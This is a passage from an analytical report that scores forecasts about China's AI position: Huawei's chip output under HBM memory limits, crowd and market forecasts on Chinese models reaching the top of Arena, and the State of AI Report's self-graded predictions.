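| 60% yield, 2 million stacks | 1,728,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 |
| 30% yield, 4 million stacks | 864,000 | 500,000 | 500,000 |

Memory limits output in this example, so output doubles if the memory supply does. Doubling the yield only adds unused dies, and the yield could fall to 9% before dies became the limit.

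The same arithmetic explains why one firm's forecasts can look contradictory. In ChinaTalk's *Dylan Breaks Huawei and Tariffs Right*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis said that SMIC could produce "millions of Ascend chips" even with a yield of only 20%. At that yield, SMIC could make dies for 5.8 million chips a year if it gave all 60,000 wafers a month to Ascend. But Patel and colleagues forecast only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs for 2026, because they expected Huawei to run out of foreign memory.

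### The memory limit

Chinese buyers had months of warning before the United States restricted HBM in December 2024. Patel and colleagues estimate that Samsung sent China 7 million stacks in the month between the announcement and enforcement. They put China's purchases from all suppliers at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs. They note that in trade talks Beijing asked for looser controls on memory rather than for lithography tools or more access to TSMC, which is good evidence that Chinese officials also saw memory as the bottleneck.

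The forecast for 2026 still failed as a forecast of total output. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI chips in the first half of the year alone, according to the IDC figures in Baptista and Che, *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*. Epoch AI's estimate for the full year, broken down by source of memory, helps explain the miss:

| Chip | Units in 2026 | Memory |
|---|---|---|
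| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | Slower memory that is not HBM |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | Rest of the foreign stockpile, stretched by HBM smuggled in 2025 |
| Ascend 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from the Chinese makers CXMT and XMC |
| Ascend 950DT | 80,000 | HBM smuggled in 2026 |

Half of the chips use no HBM. When a language model answers a question, it first processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of arithmetic but moves relatively little data to and from memory. It then writes the answer piece by piece, reading its parameters from memory again for each piece. Huawei designed the 950PR for the first stage, where slow memory matters least, and kept its scarce HBM for the 950DT. Patel and colleagues had considered slower memory but dismissed it as unsuitable for leading models or for large-scale use.

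Their forecast for chips with Chinese HBM did much better, since Epoch AI's figure of 240,000 is just below their range. That was partly luck, because they were counting 910Cs, which use eight stacks of HBM each, and the 950DT uses only four.

Even the 240,000 figure is doubtful. Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* found late in the year that no Chinese company could yet make HBM in volume. CXMT's most advanced version was reportedly still in trial production. Huawei says it designs its own HBM but hasn't said who manufactures it. If Tom's Hardware is right, Huawei is either making fewer 950DTs than Epoch AI thinks or getting more HBM from abroad.

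Smuggled memory is even harder to count. Epoch AI estimated it from the revenue of two Samsung distributors, treating all revenue above their normal level as smuggling and converting it into memory at an assumed $15 per gigabyte. It calls the estimate "highly speculative".

### Dies, chips and processing power

Many of the published numbers are counts of different things, such as dies or chips. MEXC News' *Huawei’s aggressive AI chip target threatens Nvidia’s market dominance* relayed a 2025 Bloomberg report that Huawei planned up to 1.6 million dies for 2026. That total consisted of 700,000 chips: 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four.

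According to *華為逆襲 AI晶片出貨拚倍增*, on the Taiwanese site United Daily News (聯合新聞網), the Wall Street Journal reported in 2026 that Huawei expected to ship about 1.5 million chips that year. This was more than double Huawei's earlier plan, although the earlier number looks slightly higher because it was in a different unit.

Stockpiles cause a different error. Bloomberg's totals included dies already in stock, and the 2025 chips used foreign memory that Huawei could not legally replace. A high count for one year is therefore a poor guide to how many chips China could make the next. SemiAnalysis gave the highest forecast for 2025 and the lowest for 2026 because it had accounted for stockpiles.

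Chip counts also don't measure how powerful each chip is. Epoch AI counts a 950 as about half an Nvidia H100, while its totals imply that the older 910C is worth about 0.8 of an H100. The 950 is weaker because Huawei made its dies smaller, probably so that more of them would work. If a 910B counts as half a 910C, SemiAnalysis's forecast for 2025 comes to roughly 580,000 H100-equivalents, compared with Epoch AI's total of 880,000 for 2026. On these figures, Huawei would make almost 90% more chips in 2026 than in 2025, but their combined computing power would be only about 50% greater.

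Even H100-equivalents overstate the performance of Huawei's chips, because they are calculated from specifications. DeepSeek's researchers found that Huawei's 910C performed about 60% as well as an H100, according to the Council on Foreign Relations.

### Output in 2026 and China's share of world compute

Epoch AI's central estimate is that Huawei will make 1.5 million chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Nvidia's chips are much more powerful, and their total computing power would equal that of 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of that, or 6% if Huawei's figure is at the top of Epoch AI's confidence interval and Nvidia's is at the bottom.

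Epoch AI notes that its estimate of 1.5 million agrees with the Wall Street Journal's report. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because half of the estimate, the 750,000 950PRs, comes from a reported Huawei target.

Two rough checks give slightly lower totals. IDC expects shipments of AI chips in China to grow 19% in 2026, and if Huawei keeps its first-half share of them, it will ship about 1.36 million. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* reported in May that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to about $12 billion. At the 2025 revenue per chip, that would be 1.3 million chips, although the mix of chips has changed. To reach 1.5 million, Huawei would have to ship 62% more chips in the second half than in the first. It might, because it planned to start full-scale shipments of the 950PR in the second half.

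The Council on Foreign Relations' scenarios for 2026 were 1 million and 2 million chips, and the actual number will probably fall between them. The Council's main conclusion hardly depends on the number, because even with 2 million chips it put Huawei's output at only 4% of Nvidia's.

China's share of installed AI compute is larger, because China also owns many Nvidia chips. Epoch AI's estimate of China's compute at the end of 2025 was about a tenth of Dean's projected world total. According to United Daily News, the research firm Bernstein put China's AI compute in 2025 at 14% of America's. If the United States had 70% of the world's AI compute, close to Patel and colleagues' estimate, China's share would also be about 10%. These estimates are very uncertain, and ChinaTalk's higher count, which includes chips rented abroad, would raise China's share.

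China's share will fall below a tenth unless it buys, rents or smuggles enough foreign chips, because its own factories will make too few. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the AI compute that China produces, which would put the national total for 2026 at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. That is less than 5% of the combined output of Nvidia and the Chinese makers, and an even smaller fraction of world output, which also includes chips from Google and others.

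Epoch AI expects the compute gap between Nvidia and Huawei to change little by 2028 if Huawei can use only Chinese HBM. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable HBM and gets 2.7 times as much compute from each gigabyte, so it produces nearly 200 times as much compute as Huawei could with Chinese HBM alone. In 2028 Nvidia's memory advantage falls to 11 times as Chinese production grows, but its advantage in compute per gigabyte rises to nine times. That leaves a gap of about 100 times, and more memory would then help Huawei less than it does now.

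United Daily News reported that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors Chinese AI chips were only two years behind American ones. He expected the shortage of production capacity to last through 2028 and to ease markedly in about five years. Epoch AI expects Chinese chips to stay three to four years behind in performance until at least 2030. In its optimistic case for Chinese memory, Huawei makes the equivalent of 12 to 18 million H100s in 2030, less than a fifth of what Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2028.

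### Huang's argument that controls help Huawei

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, says the controls have forced an American company to cede China's $50 billion AI chip market to Huawei, as Baptista and Che report. He wants to sell more chips in China, so he has a reason to present Huawei as a strong rival.

IDC's figures support him on market share. Nvidia's share of shipments in China fell from 55% in 2025 to 34% in the first half of 2026. Chinese makers had 41% in 2025, and the five largest alone had 47% in the first half of 2026. But Beijing, like Washington, restricted purchases of Nvidia chips. It required companies to seek approval before importing even the chips that American rules allowed. According to United Daily News, a Chinese vice-premier warned big AI companies that anyone who refused domestic chips was a traitor.

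Huang has also exaggerated. Tom's Hardware reported in May 2026 that he had confirmed Nvidia's share of the Chinese market was zero, yet IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips shipped there from January to June. IDC did not say which products these were or whether they included smuggled chips, so he may have meant only legal sales of Nvidia's better chips. Huang also said China was "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking, which cannot be true if it is years behind. Chris McGuire disputed the remark in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*.

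According to the Council on Foreign Relations, fear of Huawei was one reason the Trump administration decided in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to China. The Council calculated that 3 million H200s would give China more computing power in 2026 than its own chipmakers could produce in a year until 2028 or 2029. An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so by Epoch AI's figures those chips would provide more than three times the computing power of Huawei's 2026 output. Nvidia's actual shipments of all types in the first half of the year were far below that pace. So although Huawei's share of the Chinese market is growing, it is not a large producer by world standards, and Huang's argument is stronger about Nvidia's lost sales than about China's computing power.

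### Which models use Chinese chips

Training a model on Ascend chips is harder than running a finished one, because thousands of chips have to exchange data constantly and sit idle whenever the software or the connections are too slow. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Ascend chips but could not complete a training run, even with help from Huawei's engineers, and went back to Nvidia chips.

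As late as September 2025, DeepSeek also ran its models mostly on Western hardware, according to Patel and colleagues. That changed with V4 in April 2026. Huawei's engineers reportedly worked with DeepSeek before the launch, and Huawei's systems could run V4 on release day. Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek's own service ran on Huawei's Ascend chips. In December 2026 DeepSeek published the software it uses to serve V4.1 Flash to large numbers of users on Ascend, as United Daily News reported in *華為新 AI 晶片訂單爆發 昇騰 950DT 交貨已排到明年下半年*.

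The 950DT runs models at 30% to 40% of the speed of Nvidia's B200, according to DeepSeek's figures. Chinese media compared those figures with Nvidia's published results and placed the 950DT slightly ahead of the H200, though the results did not come from the same controlled test. That ranking is surprisingly high for a chip with half the arithmetic power of an H100, but the speed of generating an answer depends heavily on how fast a chip can read its memory, and the 950DT reads memory about as fast as the H100.

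The large 950DT systems that Huawei intends for training were still in testing in December. No public evidence yet shows that any leading Chinese developer has trained a flagship model mainly on domestic chips. DeepSeek's V5 may be the first, if the Wall Street Journal's unnamed sources are right about how DeepSeek is training it. Slow deliveries could delay others, because some companies that ordered 950DTs in autumn 2026 will not receive them until the second half of 2027.

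### Scoring the output forecasts

For 2025, IDC's count of shipments and Epoch AI's estimate of production agree closely enough to score forecasts of finished chips against them. No such count exists for chips made entirely in China, because Huawei does not disclose where its dies and memory come from. Full-year figures for 2026 are not yet available.

| Forecast | Year | Verdict at December 2026 |
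|---|---|---|
| Kessler, June 2025: at most 200,000 Ascend chips | 2025 | Wrong: Huawei shipped about 812,000 |
| Patel and colleagues, September 2025: 805,000 | 2025 | Right |
| Council on Foreign Relations, December 2025: 400,000 as the median, 800,000 as the aggressive case | 2025 | Median wrong, aggressive case right |
| Patel and colleagues: 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs, using Chinese HBM | 2026 | Partly right: far too low for total output, close to Epoch AI's estimate for chips with Chinese HBM |
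| Bloomberg's sources, 2025: 1.6 million dies, or 700,000 chips | 2026 | Not yet decided, but probably too low: 572,000 chips by June |
| Council on Foreign Relations: 1 million as the median, 2 million as the aggressive case | 2026 | Not yet decided |
| Huawei's expectation, reported by the Wall Street Journal: 1.5 million | 2026 | Not yet decided |
| Epoch AI: Huawei's compute output under 4% of Nvidia's | 2026 | Not yet decided |
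| Huang: controls cede the Chinese market to Huawei | None | Partly right: Huawei gained share, but Beijing's own policy contributed |
| Huang: China "nanoseconds behind" in chipmaking | Current at the time | Wrong |

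## Crowd forecasts on Chinese models reaching the top

Forecasting platforms require members to give a probability, which most public statements about AI leads leave out. Each question has written resolution criteria. Members revise their probabilities as news comes in, and the platform combines them into one crowd forecast. Since late 2024, several platforms have run questions on how high Chinese models would rank on Arena.

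### A place in the top three

On 7 October 2024 the think tank RAND asked its crowd of analysts, specialists and members of the public whether a Chinese model would rank first, second or third on Arena's overall leaderboard within the next 12 months (RAND Forecasting Initiative, *In the next 12 months, will a Large Language Model built by a Chinese organization…?*, 2024). RAND counted an organisation as Chinese if it had its headquarters in mainland China, did most of its language-model work there, or had mainland owners who controlled at least half of it. RAND named Alibaba, 01.AI and Zhipu AI as examples, but not DeepSeek.

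RAND's crowd thought a Chinese model would probably miss the top three. Its forecast was about 28% on 31 October and 24% three weeks later, according to RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* (2024). Members disagreed widely; on 31 October, one entered 25% and another entered 4%. By 23 January 2025, 88 people had made 231 forecasts, and the crowd's forecast was 30%. DeepSeek-R1, released three days earlier, ranked third that day, and the question resolved "Yes".

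The crowd's Brier score is (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49, almost twice the 0.25 for a constant forecast of 50%. The member who forecast 4% would have scored 0.92 if they had kept that forecast.

This one result is only weak evidence that the crowd judged badly. It doubles the odds that the true chance was 60% rather than the crowd's 30%. Anyone who had good reasons for 30% in October 2024 could still reasonably think those reasons were good.

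R1 reached third place 108 days after the question opened. The speed was more surprising than the event itself, because a 30% chance spread evenly over a year implies only about a 9% chance in the first 108 days.

The crowd forecast was still at 30% three days after R1 came out, which is odd. Forecasts on the platform stayed valid for a month, so the final figure probably included some entered before the release.

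Members may also have overlooked that Arena's ranking method made the top three easier to reach than it sounds. At the time, a model's rank was one plus the number of models significantly better than it, meaning those whose margin of error lay entirely above its own. Suppose a new model scores 1,350 with a margin of 10 points, and a rival scores 1,365 with a margin of 6. The rival doesn't lower the new model's rank, because the bottom of the rival's range (1,359) is below the top of the new model's (1,360). Several models could therefore share third place, and a new model with few votes, and so a wide margin, could rank higher than its score alone would suggest.

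The crowd was still less pessimistic about China than some executives had been that year. In the spring, Tsai and Schmidt had both suggested that China was two or more years behind, which would have left it very little chance of having a top-three model within 12 months.

### Beating one company at a time

On 12 March 2025 another forecasting site, Metaculus, asked four questions about whether a Chinese model would have a higher Arena Score than all of a given company's models at the end of that month. The question about Anthropic, *Will a Chinese model have a higher Arena Score than all Anthropic models…?* (2025), resolved "Yes", and those about Google, OpenAI and xAI resolved "No". Each question had 32 forecasters and opened and closed on the same day. Some of the forecasters may have been bots, which Metaculus allowed.

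For the Anthropic question, Metaculus displays a crowd forecast of 65%, which looks like a good forecast of something that happened. The score it recorded does not fit that figure. Metaculus calculates what it calls a baseline score as

100 × (1 + log₂ *p*),

where *p* is the probability that the crowd gave to the actual outcome. A forecast of 50% scores 0 and a correct forecast of 100% scores 100. At 65% the crowd would have scored about +38, but its recorded score is −28.7. Solving for *p* gives 2^(−1.287), or about 41%.

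The displayed figure and the score therefore seem to come from different moments or different sets of forecasts. The middle half of the individual forecasts ran from 30% to 81%, so a few more forecasts could have moved the combined figure substantially. The 41% is the fairer number to judge because Metaculus scored it. Its Brier score is 0.35, compared with 0.12 for the displayed 65%.

The same check makes little difference for the other two questions. On Metaculus' Google question, the baseline score of 54.5 implies that the crowd gave a Chinese model a 27% chance, while the site displays 25%. On Metaculus' OpenAI question, the score of 49.9 implies 29%, while the site displays 26%. The average Brier score for the three questions is 0.17, which is better than a constant forecast of 50% would have achieved.

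The crowd's combined forecast did better than its typical member's on all three questions, as shown by positive peer scores, which Metaculus calculates by comparing the crowd's forecast with those of individual participants. This was true even of the Anthropic question, on which the crowd did worse than a constant forecast of 50%.

These questions had only 19 days to run, so they mostly tested whether forecasters had looked at the leaderboard. A company that was ahead on 12 March would probably still be ahead on 31 March. If R1 was already above Anthropic's models, as its third place in January suggests, a forecast of no change meant "Yes", and the crowd should have given that answer a probability far above 41%.

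The answers also imply at most a 27% chance that a Chinese model would lead the whole board. To do so, it would have to beat all four American companies, and the chance of that can't be higher than the chance of beating any one of them.

### First place in 2026

After R1, the questions moved from the top few places to first place. Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, regularly asks which organisation will be first on Arena's text leaderboard on a particular day, with ties on rank going to the organisation with the higher score. Its *Which organization's large language model (LLM) will be ranked first…?* (2025) covered 22 May 2026, and a later version covered 13 November 2026. Both questions grouped all Chinese organisations into a single option, "a Chinese organization".

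| Option | Forecast in December 2025 for 22 May 2026 | Forecast in January 2026 for 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 52% | 41% |
| OpenAI | 20% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 13% | 13% |
| xAI | 7% | 14% |
| A Chinese organisation | 6% | 10% |
| Another organisation | 3% | 2% |

Anthropic was almost certainly first in May. Struct's *Will Company A have the best AI model at the end of…?* shows that around 20 May, traders gave Anthropic a 96% chance of leading Arena at the end of the month. AI Info Trend's *Which AI Model Reigns Supreme in 2026* also listed Claude Opus 4.6 first for text.

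Google won in November. In mid-October, its Gemini 4 Argon led Arena's text leaderboard with 1,525 points, and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3, was 16th with 1,488, according to *Arena 公布 2026 年第 42 周 AI 大模型周榜* (2026) from the Chinese technology site IT之家. In the week of 13 November, IT之家 listed Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 1,526 and Argon second with 1,522. Meta's Muse Wonder was third with 1,511. It might have tied Google on rank under Arena's older rule, but Google would have won the tie on score. Kimi K3 had fallen to 20th, 39 points behind the leader, which was the same gap that Stanford HAI reported between the United States and China in March.

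The crowd did very well on the Chinese option alone, with Brier scores of 0.003 for the December forecast and 0.01 for the January one. It did less well on the whole question. There, the Brier score is the sum of the squared errors for all six options and runs from 0 (perfect) to 2, and giving each option an equal chance would score 0.83. The January forecast scored 0.435. The December forecast scored 1.08, worse than equal chances, because it put more than half its weight on Google and only 13% on Anthropic.

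The site's forecasters have made this mistake before. At one point they gave OpenAI a 57% chance of being first on 16 May 2025 and no other company more than 14%, according to Good Judgment Open, but Google was first by 21 May. They can also change their minds quickly. On the first day of a question opened in February on which company would be first on 29 May 2026, they gave Anthropic a 34% chance and Google 29.5%, although Google still led the leaderboard.

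Forecasts look far better at the close of a question. The crowd's final forecasts on Good Judgment Open gave Google an 84% chance on the question for 30 September 2025 and a 93% chance on the question for 14 November 2025, and Google was first both times. By then a forecaster could nearly read the answer off the leaderboard. The forecasts made five and ten months ahead are a harder test and a more useful one for planning.

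On Polymarket, a prediction market, traders buy shares that pay a dollar if an event happens, so a price of three cents implies a chance of about 3%. Its market *Will a Chinese AI model become #1 by June 30?* opened in November 2025 and would have paid out if a Chinese model had the highest Arena score by 30 June 2026, even in a tie. A copy of the page from mid-May shows a chance of 3%, after trades worth about $236,000. The leading Chinese models were then 40 to 80 points behind. As of July, no Chinese model had taken and held first place, according to State of AI, so the answer was "No" and the 3% forecast has a Brier score of 0.001.

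A second market runs to the end of the year and does not count ties. In mid-May, Polymarket's *Will a Chinese company have the best AI model by December 31?* stood at 9%. That price is a weaker guide because only about $10,600 had been traded. A trader certain of "No" could have bought a share for 91 cents and earned 10%, but only by holding it for seven and a half months. In the last full week of November, IT之家 listed Kimi K3 in 22nd place, still 39 points behind Google. The market remains open, but a Chinese company would need a very large gain in December for it to resolve "Yes".

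### Whether the crowds underrated China

The table scores each forecast only on what it implied about Chinese models. For Metaculus it uses the probabilities calculated from the baseline scores.

| Question about a Chinese model | Crowd's probability | Outcome | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAND Forecasting Initiative: in Arena's top three within 12 months | 30% at close, January 2025 | Yes | 0.49 |
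| Metaculus: above all Anthropic models at the end of March 2025 | 41% (65% displayed) | Yes | 0.35 |
| Metaculus: above all Google models | 27% (25% displayed) | No | 0.07 |
| Metaculus: above all OpenAI models | 29% (26% displayed) | No | 0.09 |
| Metaculus: above all xAI models | – | No | – |
| Good Judgment Open: first on 22 May 2026 | 6% in December 2025 | No, almost certainly | 0.003 |
| Good Judgment Open: first on 13 November 2026 | 10% in January 2026 | No | 0.01 |
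| Polymarket: first by 30 June 2026 | 3% in mid-May 2026 | No | 0.001 |
| Polymarket: first by 31 December 2026 | 9% in mid-May 2026 | Not yet decided | – |

At first sight, the crowds were too pessimistic about Chinese models getting near the top, since they gave the two events that happened chances of only 30% and 41%. Their low forecasts for a Chinese model taking first place look about right, as none did.

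Sorting forecasts by outcome produces this pattern however good the forecasters are, because any probability below 100% looks too low once the event has happened, and a small one looks about right when it hasn't. A fairer test is to group the forecasts by the probability the crowd gave and count how many of the events happened. Four forecasts were between 27% and 41%, which together imply 1.3 events, and two happened. If the four questions were independent, at least two events would happen 38% of the time, so this result is no sign of a bias against China.

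It doesn't rule one out either. If the true chances had been twice as high as the crowds said, about 2.5 events would have been expected, which is closer to the actual count than the number the crowds' forecasts implied. The questions also overlapped. R1 settled RAND's question in January, and DeepSeek's models probably also kept a Chinese company above Anthropic two months later, so the crowds may have been marked down twice for missing one development.

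The crowds' success in forecasting first place is even weaker evidence of skill. No Chinese model had ever led the board, so predicting no change meant answering "No" every time, and someone who always gave China a 0% chance would have beaten all three crowds. The results were compatible with the crowds' forecasts of 3% to 10%, but also with many other numbers. If the true chance had been 15% each time, there would have been a 61% chance that no Chinese model won any of the three.

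The questions also differed in when a model had to be near the top. For RAND's question, a place in the top three on any day during a year was enough. Good Judgment Open's questions depended on the rankings on one day chosen in advance. Developers behind the leader do much better under the first rule, because their models rank highest just after a release. Baidu's ERNIE ranked second in the world for text late in 2025, according to 中評社's *中國大模型正躋身全球第一梯隊* (2025). A question about the top three at any time that year would have resolved "Yes", but one about the top three on 13 November 2026 would have resolved "No" by a wide margin.

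### What a place on Arena leaves out

Forecasters like Arena because it publishes results every day. But it is a narrow measure of which country leads in AI, and by late 2026 it was not a good guide to which models were the most capable. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the highest score on the Epoch Capabilities Index when it came out in November. On Arena's text leaderboard it had 1,502 points, one fewer than Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released in February. No OpenAI model was in Arena's top ten, although OpenAI had shared first place on the Epoch index in October.

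Votes reveal little about ability on very hard problems, so a Chinese company could take first place with a model that people enjoy talking to while American models remained better at research or cybersecurity. A Chinese model could also have the strongest abilities without topping the leaderboard.

Ranks are also distorted because Arena ranks models separately, including several from the same company. Kimi K3 scored 1,488 in both mid-October and late November, but it fell from 16th to 22nd as other companies' new models moved above it. In mid-November, Anthropic held five of the top eight places. A forecast about rank is therefore partly a forecast of how many models American companies will release. The score gap is steadier. Kimi K3 was 37 points behind the leader in mid-October and 39 behind in late November.

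Other measures put China either further behind or in front. In November 2026 Gemini 4 Argon scored 73.62 on SuperCLUE, a Chinese benchmark covering agentic coding, mathematics, long documents, following instructions and avoiding made-up answers. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 61.46, according to HK01's *最新AI模型排名出爐 Gemini力壓GPT登頂 DeepSeek跌出三甲* (2026). But in August, seven of the ten most-used models, ranked by the amount of text processed, were Chinese and DeepSeek V4 Flash was first, according to DonanımHaber's *En popüler LLM modelleri açıklandı*. As with the OpenRouter figures, low prices explain some of that popularity.

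Governments that ask who leads in AI usually care about more than who has the best chatbot. In *U.S.-China Competition for Artificial Intelligence Markets*, Wang and Siler-Evans (2026) compared how much people around the world use each country's models, and examined whether price, language support and diplomacy might explain the difference. They found that Chinese models had largely closed the gap in the number of languages they support. Chinese models are cheaper, but most users never notice because companies in both countries offer free versions. China also engages more countries on AI than the United States does, earlier and more often, though Wang and Siler-Evans doubt that diplomacy influences which models ordinary people use. Arena's leaderboard doesn't measure any of these factors, or how many chips a country has.

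State of AI sensibly says that a Chinese model taking first place "would not settle the AI race" but would undermine the assumption that the public frontier is American. Buyers and officials look at leaderboards, so a change at the top could affect what they buy and which policies they support, even if the gap in ability had hardly changed.

### Questions about ability

Forecasters could ask about measured ability instead, but they would then depend on an index that its publisher may revise. In May 2025, RAND Forecasting Initiative's *What will the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index score for DeepSeek’s highest scoring model be…?* (2025) asked for the score at the end of that year. R1 was then DeepSeek's best model, with 60 points. An administrator voided the question without giving a reason. A change in the index would have been enough to justify voiding it, because the question did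 not say which version to use.

RAND has since closed its Forecasting Initiative, so the crowd will make no more forecasts there that could show whether it had learned from R1. The programme's archive has scores for only 298 of the 409 questions it published.

During 2026, Sentinel, a group of forecasters who watch for large-scale risks, gave a 73% chance, with a range of 65% to 80%, that a Chinese model would score at least 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index by March 2027. This question is better designed than one about rank, because a fixed threshold doesn't move when American companies release new models. The forecast therefore tests only how fast Chinese developers improve.

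In April the same group had estimated when an open model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The average answer was 15 December 2026, with a 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028. One reader asked how the two forecasts fitted together, and whether the group had set a lower bar for "Mythos-level" than the score of 160 used in the later forecast. The April forecast had no numerical threshold, so people could disagree about whether it had come true. The later forecast could also be hard to judge because Epoch AI's scores shift between editions. If the best Chinese model scores 159 in March, the result may depend on which edition the judge uses.

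## Expert surveys and self-graded annual predictions

The people who write an annual prediction list also decide later whether their forecasts were right, whereas on a forecasting platform one group writes the questions and another answers them. One well-known list appears in the *State of AI Report*, which the venture capital firm Air Street Capital publishes each October. The 2025 list included a forecast that a Chinese company would take the lead on a leaderboard. Expert surveys tend to have stricter rules, but few of their questions are about who will lead.

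### A Chinese lead on "a major leaderboard"

The forecast, published on 9 October 2025 for the following year, was that "A Chinese lab overtakes the US lab dominated frontier on a major leaderboard". LMArena and Artificial Analysis were given as examples of such leaderboards. The State of AI Report (2025) said that OpenAI still had a narrow lead, and the launch essay, Air Street Press' *The State of AI 2025* (2025), called China "a credible and popular #2". The forecast therefore predicted a change of leader.

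State of AI later explained that DeepSeek's R1 had beaten OpenAI's o1 by fractions of a point, and that when the gap was that small, an overtake was "a matter of release timing". But by October 2025 OpenAI had released stronger models, o3 and GPT-5, and no Chinese model had passed even o3 on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

In July 2026 the same page set a standard for taking the lead. The result had to reflect broad ability, survive routine updates to the leaderboard and be strong enough to change practitioners' opinions. In the page's words, "A narrow subtask win does not clear the bar." The page does not mention Kimi K3, which came out on 16 July, so the standard probably predates K3's results.

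K3 entered WebDev, Arena's leaderboard for front-end coding, in first place. A day after K3's release, scaling01 noted that it ranked third on the Artificial Analysis index, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

The 2026 edition, published on 8 October, graded the forecast a hit. The scorecard, *AI predictions for 2027* (State of AI Report, 2026), acknowledges that WebDev was "one major task leaderboard" and that K3's lead was neither overall nor sustained. Benaich (2026) also wrote in *State of AI Report 2026* that the team had been right about a Chinese lab topping "a major task leaderboard", but the original forecast did not contain the word "task". In the same essay, he called the frontier a race between Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. He wrote that Anthropic led Artificial Analysis's index and Google led Arena, so American companies led both leaderboards the forecast had given as examples.

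The grade depends on the rule:

| Rule | What happened | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| First on any major board, on any day | K3 led WebDev in July | Hit |
| First on an overall board, on any day | K3 entered the Artificial Analysis index in third place, and no Chinese model led Arena's text board | Miss |
| First on an overall board, and still first after routine updates | No Chinese model led one at all | Miss |
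| The right event at a smaller size than forecast | K3 led a narrower board than the forecast's examples | Partial |

There is a case for calling it a hit, because the word "overall" wasn't in the forecast and WebDev is one of Arena's boards. The State of AI Report (2026) also promises never to edit a forecast after publication, so the grader arguably shouldn't have to follow an explanation added nine months later. But the explanation showed what the writers took the forecast to mean, and it named the same two leaderboards as the original.

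Counting first place on any leaderboard also makes the forecast much easier to fulfil than it sounds, because there are leaderboards for many separate skills. If Chinese developers had an independent 10% chance of topping each of ten boards during the year, they would have a 65% chance (1 − 0.9¹⁰) of topping at least one. The real figure would probably be lower, because a model that does well on one board tends to do well on others.

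A grade of "partial" fits best under the State of AI Report's own rules. The report gives that grade to a forecast that was "directionally right but failed a specific condition", and lists "the right event at the wrong size" as an example.

### The record behind the grade

The State of AI Report has graded 69 forecasts since 2018, with 33 hits, 13 partials and 23 misses. Its hit rate is 48%, or 57% with half credit for partials. Regrading the China forecast from a hit to a partial would lower the second figure by less than a point. The change would have a larger effect on the score for the ten forecasts made in 2025, which had two hits, five partials and three misses. With half credit for partials, that score would fall from 45% to 40%, or to 35% if the China forecast were graded a miss.

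The other 2025 forecast marked correct was also graded generously. It was that a major AI lab would return to "open-sourcing frontier models to win over the current US administration". The scorecard cites models from Poolside and Nvidia and a commitment from Reflection, but none of these companies has ever led the Epoch index. Its only indication of the motive is that major labs supported American advocacy for open weights.

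The team claimed five hits and two partials out of ten for the previous year's forecasts. The LessWrong post *2025 State of AI Report and Predictions* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who said that the team graded itself "HARSHLY" and could have claimed seven or eight correct.

The State of AI Report argues that its hit rate shouldn't be compared with a coin flip because most of its forecasts are about unlikely events. That is fair, but the forecasts have no probabilities attached, so nobody can tell how unlikely the writers thought the events were. If they had given every forecast an 80% chance, their average Brier score would be about 0.35, counting partly correct forecasts as failures. That is worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by giving every forecast a 50% chance.

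In July 2026, before the latest grades, geopolitics and hardware were among the weakest topics. With half credit for partials, the four geopolitics forecasts scored 38% and the eight hardware forecasts scored 44%. These samples are too small to show a particular weakness in either topic. A forecaster who got 53% of forecasts fully right, the overall rate at that time, would get at most one of four fully right 27% of the time, and at most three of eight 30% of the time.

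The geopolitics score is also a poor measure of forecasts about national leads, because three of the four forecasts it covers concerned investments or acquisitions. The fourth, from 2018, was that a lab in China would make "a significant research breakthrough". The scorecard counts it as a hit because Chinese labs won a video-recognition contest and trained an image-recognition model in four minutes, but whether that was a "significant" breakthrough is a matter of opinion. The 2025 leaderboard forecast does not affect the geopolitics score, because the scorecard files it under research.

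Some of the predictions missed because they were too early. In 2018 the team predicted that access to Taiwanese and South Korean chipmakers would become an explicit part of the US-China trade war within a year. This did not happen, but chips were central to American export controls by 2022. In 2021 the team predicted that Anthropic would publish work good enough to make it a "third pole" of AGI research. That also missed its one-year deadline, but Anthropic took first place on the Epoch index with Claude 3 Opus in early 2024.

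The 2024 edition had two clearer successes. It predicted that challengers would fail to weaken Nvidia's market position, and Nvidia was still dominant a year later. It also predicted that an open alternative to o1 would surpass it "across a range of reasoning benchmarks", and R1 did so about three months later, according to DeepSeek's own figures. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, R1 scored 49.2% and o1 scored 48.9%, a difference of one or two tasks. State of AI acknowledges that o1 still scored higher on other tests.

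| Forecast | Made in | Published grade | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese lab to make a "significant research breakthrough" | 2018 | Hit | Too vague to score |
| Access to Asian chipmakers to become part of the trade war | 2018 | Miss | Wrong on timing |
| Anthropic to become a "third pole" of AGI research | 2021 | Miss | Wrong on timing |
| No meaningful dent in Nvidia's position | 2024 | Hit | Right |
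| Open model to surpass o1 on a range of benchmarks | 2024 | Hit | Right on published scores, by tiny margins |
| Major lab to open frontier models to win over the administration | 2025 | Hit | Partly right |
| Chinese lab to overtake the American frontier on a major leaderboard | 2025 | Hit | Partly right |

None of the nine forecasts for 2027 is about China's position, open models or one company's lead over another.

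### What expert surveys have asked

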